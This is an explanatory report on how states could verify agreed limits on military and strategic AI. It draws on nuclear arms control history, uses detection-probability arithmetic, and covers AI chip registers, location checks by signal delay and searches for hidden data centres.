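# Verifying Limits on Military and Strategic AI Between States

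## What states would have to check

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping a rule it has agreed to. Governments have done this for nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and later for chemical ones. Artificial intelligence now raises the same need. Armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence, recommend targets and steer vehicles. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Lonergan finds that the United States and China share a concern about the risks, especially where AI affects decisions on nuclear weapons. But even a government willing to accept a limit has to consider that a rival might sign and then cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that one-sided restraint can leave the honest state weaker without reducing the danger much.

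Compliance means keeping the rule. Monitoring means collecting data, such as satellite pictures or inspectors' counts. Verification includes both monitoring and deciding whether the data amount to a breach, though some specialists use the word only for the decision. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) describes that decision as more political than technical, because treaty wording can be loose and the evidence nearly always leaves some doubt. Enforcement means states acting on a finding. Nuclear practice separates verification from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, does the verifying. When it finds an apparent breach, it reports the case, mainly to the UN Security Council, and leaves the response to states.

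Most arms control evidence starts with a declaration, a state's formal statement of what it holds or does. New START, a 2010 treaty that expired in February 2026, capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 a side. Both governments had 45 days to report their warheads, missiles and launchers, and they updated this data every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Declarations can be false, so inspectors check them on site. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how a visiting team could pick one missile at short notice and count its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. Each side could make 18 inspections a year.

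National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which work without the other side's help. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water relied on them entirely. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Washington and Moscow had discussed a ban on all tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for banning the tests that each could detect from outside. An agreement on AI would come under the same pressure to limit only what each state could observe for itself.

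### Two nuclear models

Writers on AI draw heavily on nuclear history. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) criticize them for often conflating two systems with different purposes.

Safeguards are checks that the IAEA makes inside a state to verify that its civilian nuclear programme serves only civilian purposes. States without nuclear weapons that joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Inspectors take samples and measurements, install seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the state's own accounts. They aim to detect promptly any diversion of enough material to matter for a weapon. For two decades, the system concentrated in practice on material that states had declared. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 showed that this could leave secret activities undetected, and in 1997 the IAEA's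 board approved a model protocol that provides for broader reporting by states and access to places beyond the declared sites.

Arms control verification takes place between states that both have the weapons and intend to keep at least some of them. They agree to limits on numbers, types or tests, and each wants to know that the other is complying. The methods vary. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, let inspectors into missile bases, whereas the monitoring network of the later comprehensive test ban works entirely at a distance. Mayhew and colleagues write that safeguards allow a lot of intrusion because they are meant to check whether a declaration is complete, while arms control concentrates on the declared weapons and allows less access because the sites are military.

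An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to address the fear that one of them is hiding a data centre. As with nuclear safeguards, this means checking for what a state has left out of its declaration, which takes wide access. But armed rivals have usually granted such access sparingly. Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework and adapted it for use against states determined to hide violations. That is reasonable as long as nobody assumes that AI inspectors would get the same access as the IAEA. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same of AI.

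Nuclear inspectors can also rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, they told one type of missile from another by measuring the neutrons each gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent, because no instrument can show ahead of time what harm a system might do. With AI, inspectors can count and touch only the hardware.

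### Chips, training and models

An AI model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets the weights by running the model on huge quantities of text, images or other data, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the finished model. Someone enters a question or a radar image, and the computer calculates a response from the weights. Both training and inference require vast amounts of arithmetic, called compute, which engineers count in operations or in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour).

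AI chips carry out many calculations at once and exchange results with neighbouring chips at high speed. Ordinary processors can do the same calculations, but slowly. Developers of leading models install thousands of AI chips in data centres, and by early 2025 the largest projects were approaching hundreds of thousands.

A verifier can therefore look for data centres of this size, which cost billions of dollars and use chips that few companies can make. A model's weights are harder to track because they fit on a few storage drives, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Electricity use is easy to notice but has many innocent explanations. For these reasons, Baker and colleagues choose compute as the thing to account for. The choice is imperfect because the chips that train a model can also run one or do scientific work unrelated to AI, so finding a chip does not show what it is being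 used for.

### Four kinds of limit

**Limits on building models.** A treaty might forbid certain research or any training run above a set amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would move the vast majority of AI chips into monitored facilities. It cites as precedent the IAEA's monitoring of more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Woolf notes that older treaties could similarly require states to keep restricted weapons at specified places. Finding a weapon anywhere else is then grounds for suspicion.

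Inspectors could learn a good deal by visiting data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe teams that count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. It also becomes less useful as developers learn to spread one training run over many sites, because several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips, each unremarkable alone, could together carry out a forbidden run. Research is even harder to monitor, since much of it leaves no large physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking a research ban but does not settle where forbidden research would begin.

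**Limits on capabilities.** These rules concern what a finished model can do, such as how much it would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. An inspector can test the model's behaviour by giving it tasks and scoring the results. The scores don't show whether the model on the test machine is the one the state actually uses, a problem that Scher and Thiergart rank alongside locating the chips and ruling out large training runs. Even if it is, the test may measure the wrong thing, because the rule has to set a maximum score on a particular test, and a model can stay under that score and still be dangerous in the way the treaty's drafters had in mind.

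**Limits on uses in weapons.** The best-known candidate for limits is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Diplomats have discussed such weapons in Geneva for years. An inspector who examines a missile or drone can see its size, its warhead and perhaps its sensors, but not the software that picks the target. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observes that a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one. Reading the code would help only temporarily, because the owner could load a different version after the inspectors left, far faster than any state can build missiles.

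CNAS suggests ways round this. States could ban a visible class of weapon, such as all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. This would be much easier to check, but it would also ban remotely piloted drones, which were not the concern. Or states could agree on conduct that others can watch, such as how uncrewed warships behave near other vessels. A software update could change that behaviour too, but a rival would have a chance of seeing the change at sea.

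**Limits on AI in nuclear command.** Nuclear command covers the systems leaders use to receive warning of an attack, decide what to do and send orders. In 2024 the United States and China agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An outside inspector could observe almost none of this control, because the software sits inside some of the most secret systems a state owns and satellite images cannot show whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or merely passed it on. CNAS concludes that a rival probably could not observe such a restriction.

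Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI in the nuclear domain may offer more room for agreement than other AI questions or other nuclear ones. But the limits that are easiest to agree on may also be the hardest for a rival to check. Some agreements, such as the 1925 Geneva protocol against gas warfare, have operated without formal verification. However, soldiers notice a gas attack and their governments can respond in kind, whereas a quiet change to a warning system gives the other side no such signal.

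### Four tasks for a verifier

Suggestions for checking an AI agreement are plentiful. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the policies in eight detailed proposals, and a single source among them lists up to a hundred. Baker and colleagues give a way of testing whether any such collection leaves a hole. They assume that states declare their large groups of AI chips and what they used them for, through technology that keeps the sensitive contents secret. The verifier then has four tasks:

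1. Check that the declared computation was as claimed. A state might report a scientific simulation while its chips trained a model.
2. Check that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. An honest declaration can still describe a breach, such as training data that includes forbidden biological sequences.
3. Account for all use of the known data centres, so that no large job ran there unreported.
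4. Rule out hidden data centres, including scattered collections of chips that a state could use together.

If the verifier succeeds at all of these checks, everything declared follows the rules and nothing large has gone undeclared, so no large violation has taken place.

In a hypothetical example, a known site holds 10,000 chips, which can supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. The state declares 15 million for training and 5 million for inference, and the verifier confirms both, leaving 1.6 million unexplained. If the smallest forbidden job takes 2,000 chips for 60 days, or 2.88 million chip-hours, the gap is too small to hide it. But the state might have another 1.6 million chip-hours at a secret site, and the two together would be enough. Baker and colleagues recognise that small violations can add up in this way, and one remedy they mention is to set the threshold for each task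 at half the overall limit. In this example the threshold would be 1.44 million, so the state would have to explain the gap at the known site.

Verification is also limited by the weakest of these tasks, because a state that wants to cheat will look for the one where it is least likely to get caught. If a verifier would detect nine in ten violations on three of the tasks but only three in ten on the other, its chance of catching a careful cheat is about three in ten, unless cheating that way is too difficult or expensive. Counting chips more accurately would therefore do little if nobody could check what the chips ran.

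The scheme deliberately covers only large jobs, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. That suits limits on building models and, given good tests, limits on capabilities. It covers much less of what happens in weapons or nuclear command, because a small model may be enough for a narrow military purpose, and a powerful one may be dangerous without running at large scale. Evidence on limits in those areas would have to come from the weapon, its operators and their records.

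A fixed threshold becomes less effective over time, even for large jobs. Chips improve and training methods grow more efficient, so a given capability takes less hardware each year. Baker and colleagues accept that no verifier could hold back a capability indefinitely. They see the verifier's task as monitoring the most advanced models long enough for others to prepare defences.

As of December 2026, states have made political commitments on military AI, but no state yet has the means to verify another's limits. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human involvement in major military action, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The AI dialogue and incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September also lack verification, as Lonergan points out.

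## How much checking is enough, and what it reveals

No verifier can expect to catch every violation, so governments that negotiate a limit must decide what chance of detection is good enough. Mathematicians took up the question in the early 1960s, when the limit under discussion was a ban on nuclear tests. In *Inspection games in arms control* (1996), Avenhaus and colleagues describe the standard tool, a model of an inspector and an inspected party that may want to break the rule and plans its violation strategically. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), Dresher worked out how best to use a fixed number of inspections on a longer series of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret tests.

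### The deterrence condition

Let G be what a state expects to gain from cheating that nobody discovers, L what it expects to lose if it gets caught, and p the probability of detection. A state that keeps the rule gains and loses nothing. Cheating is worth, on average,

(1 − p) × G − p × L

and it does not pay when this is below zero, which means when

p > G / (G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 4, a detection probability just above 20% is enough. With the same loss, the verifier needs more than 71% if G = 10 and more than 96% if G = 100. The required probability depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so the units don't matter.

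This is why belief in a decisive AI advantage makes verification so much harder. A government that expects a secret training run to give it slightly better logistics software has little reason to risk exposure. One that expects lasting military superiority may accept a high risk, even if it is quite wrong. It may also expect a smaller loss, since a state with such superiority could withstand much of the punishment. If L falls from 4 to 1 while G stays at 10, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 71% to 91%.

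The loss also depends on whether anyone acts on a finding. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If a state considering cheating believes this and expects no loss (L = 0), even certain detection will not deter it.

The formula also assumes that a state loses its gain when it gets caught. If the verifier finds out only after the state has secured the advantage, the state keeps G either way, and the condition becomes p > G / L. With G = 1 and L = 4, the required detection probability is 25%, only slightly higher than before. If G is 10 instead, even certain detection is not enough.

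Negotiators can use these numbers to see which quantities they are arguing about, but not to decide how many inspectors to hire, because nobody can measure G for an AI system that does not exist yet.

### Adding checks together

A verifier can combine several weak checks. If six independent checks would each catch a given violation 30% of the time, the chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Together they would catch it about 88% of the time, which exceeds even the 71% threshold.

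The calculation holds only if the checks are independent. If four of the six rely on the same chip records, a state that learns to falsify those records defeats all four at once. The verifier then has closer to three checks, which together catch about 66%, again below the threshold. A cheating state will look for such shared weaknesses, so it is risky to assume that checks fail independently just because different teams run them. The checks must also cover the same violation, because six ways of monitoring a declared data centre do not help detect a hidden one.

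Detectors also wrongly flag some permitted activity, and the share they flag is called the false-alarm rate. An instrument that measures a data centre's power use every five minutes takes 288 readings a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it produces about three false alarms a day at that site, or more than 1,000 a year. Reducing that to one a year would require a rate of about one in 100,000. Waiting for several alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than one might expect, because the permitted job that set off the first alarm will often still be running five minutes later.

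Extra checks make false alarms more common. If six independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of readings and any one of them can raise the alarm, together they will wrongly flag nearly 6%, or about 17 a day. The verifier can demand stronger evidence before it reacts, but it will then miss more real violations, so a detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. If an honest state runs a risk f of wrongful punishment, the expected value of honesty falls below zero, and the condition becomes p > (G + f × L) / (G + L). With G = 1, L = 4 and f = 10%, the required detection probability rises from 20% to 28%. False alarms can also lead to violence. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) describes how the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons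 production.

### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators at the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963 argued largely about false alarms. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so seismologists could not always tell them apart. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to a share of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory.

Early estimates of how many seismic events would remain doubtful under a test ban varied widely, as Richards and Zavales (1996) show in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (a comprehensive test ban treaty). In 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva and recommended a network of about 170 monitoring posts, which they expected to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Soviet experts thought this would leave about 20 doubtful events a year, and American experts thought it could leave up to 100. In 1959 Carl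 Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress to expect between 100 and 500 in the Soviet Union and China alone. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number of doubtful events would be about zero.

The United States usually demanded 20 inspections a year. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain the figure as a 20% sample of unidentified events. If an inspection was certain to uncover a test, one secret explosion would have had a one-in-five chance of being detected, exactly the threshold for G = 1 and L = 4. A series of five would have had about a 67% chance of being detected at least once.

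According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three inspections in 1960 but withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev returned to two or three, apparently believing that an American negotiator had already offered between two and four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the negotiator had mentioned no number other than eight to ten. This was already a large cut, and Kennedy had hoped that the Soviet side would match it. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet diplomat Fedorenko argues that the Americans' readiness to halve their number proved that the original number had never had any foundation.

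By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. This seems right, but the difference still mattered. American data from 1962 suggested that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above the magnitude then associated with a 20-kiloton test. Seven visits would have covered 47% to 70% of them, and three visits 20% to 30%. Three visits might have deterred a government with little to gain from one more test, but probably not one that expected a breakthrough. Smaller explosions would have been hidden among many more tremors.

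The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, and Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades. They conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. Pessimistic estimates of seismic monitoring, based at first on a single underground explosion, had helped to block a ban that would soon have been verifiable. Better seismology might not have been enough to secure a full ban, though. They doubt that Congress would have supported one even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow.

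Khrushchev had another reason to refuse inspections. Burr and Montford quote his memoirs as saying that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy had offered any reasonable safeguard against spying on the way to a site, but that could not help much if the problem was the inspectors' presence in the country.

### What inspectors learn besides

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a general theory on this worry. In their model, one state might arm and another wants to make sure it doesn't. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but it may also show the monitoring state where to strike or how weak its rival is. Above some level of openness, the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. If deterrence requires a 70% chance of detection and the inspected state cannot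 safely allow more than 50%, no deal is possible, no matter how much both would save by not arming.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. A large G might push the required detection probability close to 100%, but the inspected state could meet that requirement by giving inspectors full access. The monitoring state would then be no worse off than without an agreement, since it would see any cheating at once and could respond as it would have anyway.

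This result assumes that the monitoring state can offer enough in return to make restraint worthwhile. That is doubtful in the case that worries people most about AI, where a leader expects a durable and decisive advantage. Daley points out that such a leader has no incentive to join even a scheme that only gives warning of large training runs. An agreement is more plausible while neither side is confident that a lead would last.

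Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and the offices of its Special Security Office. Saddam Hussein lived in the palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and the security office guarded him as well as concealing the weapons programmes. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to bring about a coup, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

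Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they might reveal how low its stocks had fallen. The naval powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies and newspaper reporters could track without inspectors.

The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can make checking less revealing. The United States first demanded access to any missile site at any time, then decided that it could not accept such visits itself. It replaced the demand with a narrower scheme that included a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Equipment or procedures of this kind form an information barrier, which gives a verifier a yes-or-no answer and keeps the underlying data secret. Washington knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations under this scheme.

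The documents leave little doubt that officials worried about exposure, but it is harder to show that this worry caused any particular negotiation to fail. In 1963, for instance, the Senate was another possible obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have so much influence because states refuse the intrusive monitoring that might satisfy those opponents. Vaynman looks more closely at domestic politics in her 2026 book. According to New Books Network's summary, she argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or by unrest can sometimes make agreement possible.

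### Military and civilian uses

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A verifier has to inspect more closely when the uses look alike, and closer inspection exposes more when the technology is widely used.

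| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, from about 1970, satellites: almost no agreements |

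Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s belong there. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspectors might have been able to determine what a given spacecraft was for, but the Reagan administration judged that they would learn too much about other military and civilian systems. It is just as hard to tell what a nuclear plant is for, but states let inspectors in, partly because inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces.

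Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. This forecast extends their theory to a case they did not test, because their comparison left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and stealth, and most military AI is of that kind.

It also treats AI as a single thing. The forecast looks sound for software inside a weapon, since the code may resemble civilian code and reading it could expose the weapon's weaknesses. A large data centre is different because outsiders can see the building and its power supply, and Daley considers this kind of monitoring moderately transparent. Inspecting the inside is riskier, because the same chips may hold a company's most valuable model, its customers' data and perhaps military work. Hardware that could confirm how it had been used without revealing the details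 of training would serve as an information barrier and let a state safely accept more openness.

Daley warns that improvements can also work against each other. AI tools that help a verifier find violations in chip records will also help it infer secrets from them. The inspected state may then hand over less information, and opponents at home can use the resulting uncertainty to demand still more intrusive checks.

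Limits are also harder to verify when a state can break them quickly. Vaynman and Volpe list the time it takes to convert a civilian asset to military use among the things that make a technology hard to monitor. In the 1930s, governments worried about airliners that an air force could convert into bombers. CNAS pointed out that software can change as soon as inspectors leave. If inspectors arrive unannounced on seven random days a year, they have about a 72% chance of being present during a 60-day training run, but only about a 2% chance of being present for a forbidden program that runs for a single day and leaves no trace. More visits would raise that chance only slowly, and continuous monitoring of a weapon's software would reveal what its owner most wants to hide.

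Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest, much as CNAS does, that states limit observable behaviour instead of capabilities. The drawback is that a rival can respond only after the damage is done.

### Sceptics and imperfect checks

Lewis, who writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, thinks the conditions for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are missing. The Cold War treaties grew out of a shared fear of nuclear war, but Lewis thinks China and Russia are unwilling to talk seriously about the risks of AI, and that China might enter negotiations mainly to slow the United States down. Lewis also doubts that others could verify limits on biological weapons remotely without the inspected state's consent. Earlier negotiators considered controls on breweries because brewing equipment can also produce biological agents.

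Part of this case weakened the month after Lewis wrote, when Washington and Beijing agreed on their AI dialogue. But talking about risks is a much smaller step than accepting inspectors, and better detectors would not create the common interest that Lewis finds lacking.

The usual reply to doubts about detection is that verification need only catch cheating large enough to matter militarily, and catch it in time to respond. The British Admiralty took this view of warships between the wars, reasoning that spies might miss a few extra tons but not a large excess. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was likewise willing to accept an "imperfect" test-ban system as long as it discouraged cheating. The alternative to imperfect verification may also be worse. Panda and McKeon note that when governments don't know what a rival can do, they find it hard to rule out the worst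 case in their planning. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted that a test ban carried some risk but thought the United States would face a greater risk without a ban.

Negotiators can also write limits that make small violations matter less. Coe and Vaynman observe that a cap of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because one hidden bomb changes little when both sides have many. By the same logic, an AI agreement that left both states with strong systems would be easier to verify than one that left them with none.

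The reply works only if governments can agree on what is significant, and they may not. In 1962 an American panel under Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defence, estimated that the proposed network could detect underground explosions in tuff, a volcanic rock, down to between 1.5 and 3 kilotons. But Nitze said the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapons design with smaller explosions. For AI, governments would have to decide how large a secret training run they could tolerate.

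They would also need to find out quickly. A battleship took years to build, so a navy that heard a rival was building one could start building its own. If a forbidden training run takes 60 days and the verifier needs 90 days from its start to gather and judge the evidence, the verifier will reach a conclusion a month after the model is finished.

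## Finding and counting AI chips and data centres

A verifier has a better chance of acting in time if it already knows where a state keeps its AI chips. It can record new chips as they leave the factory, which is fairly easy because few companies make them. It also has to look for chips that states bought earlier and never declared, and nobody has a complete list of those.

### From the factory to the scrapheap

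*How to Catch a GPU* points out how few companies control AI chip production. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes almost all advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the machines that print the finest circuits on silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps an AI processor supplied with data. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins processor to memory. An inspector at the packaging plant could count most finished chips before they were sold and compare the total with the parts that went in. If 100,000 processors arrived and 90,000 finished chips left, the inspector would ask to see 10,000 rejects.

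A correct count at the factory doesn't show who will receive the chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Foreign suppliers' records will also cover less of Chinese production over time. The research group Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei's output, so memory is worth counting. But it expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories make more memory themselves. A verifier would then need access to those factories to count it.

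Chips are harder to follow once they are on sale. Tavenner (2026) explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at each step. One estimate is that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Such figures are very uncertain because they are based on detected smuggling, and nobody knows what share of all smuggling that is. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, has traced smuggling routes through university purchases and through Southeast Asia.

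Installation is another good time to count chips, since they usually stay in the same building for years. Inspectors would also need to monitor disposal, because a state could report 5,000 old chips as scrap and move them to a secret site. Inspectors would therefore want to see the chips destroyed, as they did with missiles under the INF Treaty.

### A register and a random sample

A chip register would list every chip's identity number, type, owner and location, and record each time a chip is sold, moved or destroyed. Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include one. Inspectors would use the register to see how many chips to expect in each building and to check whether the totals add up.

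Suppose factories have shipped a million chips. The register shows 940,000 in data centres, 30,000 in storage or transit, and 20,000 destroyed. The remaining 10,000 would fill a large data centre, so a register that is 99% complete can still leave room for a serious violation.

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip at a site. They can pick entries from the register at random and ask to see those chips. If a share s of the declared chips is missing, a sample of n chips will include at least one missing chip with a probability of about

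1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If a state declares 10,000 chips at a site but has secretly moved 2,000 of them, inspectors who check a sample of 14 have a 96% chance of discovering that some are missing. If only 100 are missing, they need to check about 300 for a 95% chance. The sample size depends mainly on the share that is missing, so checking 14 would work almost as well at a site with 100,000 chips if a fifth were missing.

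The inspectors have to choose the sample of chips themselves and arrive before the host can borrow chips from another site. They also have to check that each chip is genuine and not an old one with a new label. Even a perfect sample only shows whether the declared chips are present. To find undeclared chips in a locked room, inspectors would have to walk through the whole building and trace its power and cooling lines.

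### Locating a chip by signal delay

Between visits, a verifier could check chips' locations remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip that was supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur but was in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur.

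A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a busy network or an indirect cable route also causes delay. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but the signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

Early estimates suggested that delay checks would be cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposed combining them with a central register and estimated that setting up the checks and running them for several years would cost under $1 million. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only have to update its chips' built-in software, and that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

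*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious about delay checks. It calls their cost feasible but "non-trivial" and argues that their shortcomings have had too little attention. CSET compared five groups of methods, including video inspections and inventory software. Only delay checks and physical inspections met all the researchers' criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up because it expects delay checks mainly to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive.

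One weakness of location checks is the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key. A small device in Malaysia could then use it to respond in place of a chip in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by features of the hardware instead, and their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, suggests on-site audits for chips that can't respond because they have no internet connection.

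These methods were designed to enforce American export controls, which mainly depend on which country a chip is in, but a treaty verifier needs to know which building it is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A state could move chips from a declared data centre to a secret one 10 miles away, and the chips would still pass every delay check. Delay checks could therefore only supplement cameras and on-site counts.

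The two governments would also have to trust whoever runs the servers. CSET recommends an independent operator certified by the US Commerce Department, which China would be unlikely to accept. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) records that China's cyber regulator had already questioned Nvidia in 2025 over an alleged ability to track its H20 chips and shut them down remotely. Huawei's chips would need a similar system, and Washington would have the same doubts about it.

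### American law and Nvidia's software

By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would leave the method open, with options including inspections, statements by companies and delay checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

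The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this is too slow and that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when an audit is due can return any chips it has moved before the auditors arrive.

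On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. By 8 December Bloomberg had reported that the House's version of the bill included the measure and that Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Beijing had denounced the plan in July.

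On 30 November, before the law required it, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the software combines server data with signal delay and already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

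### Searching for undeclared sites

A search for hidden chips can start with purchases. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of the largest data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, accounts for only 15% of the chips.

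*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes other sources of evidence and ways to defeat each. Customs records might show a region importing far more chips than its declared data centres need, but a state can use older chips or make its own. Banks can report unusual payments, but buyers can set up shell companies. Satellites can detect cooling equipment and heat, but a state can build underground or pump the heat into a lake. Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load, unless the data centre is inside a power station or generates its own supply.

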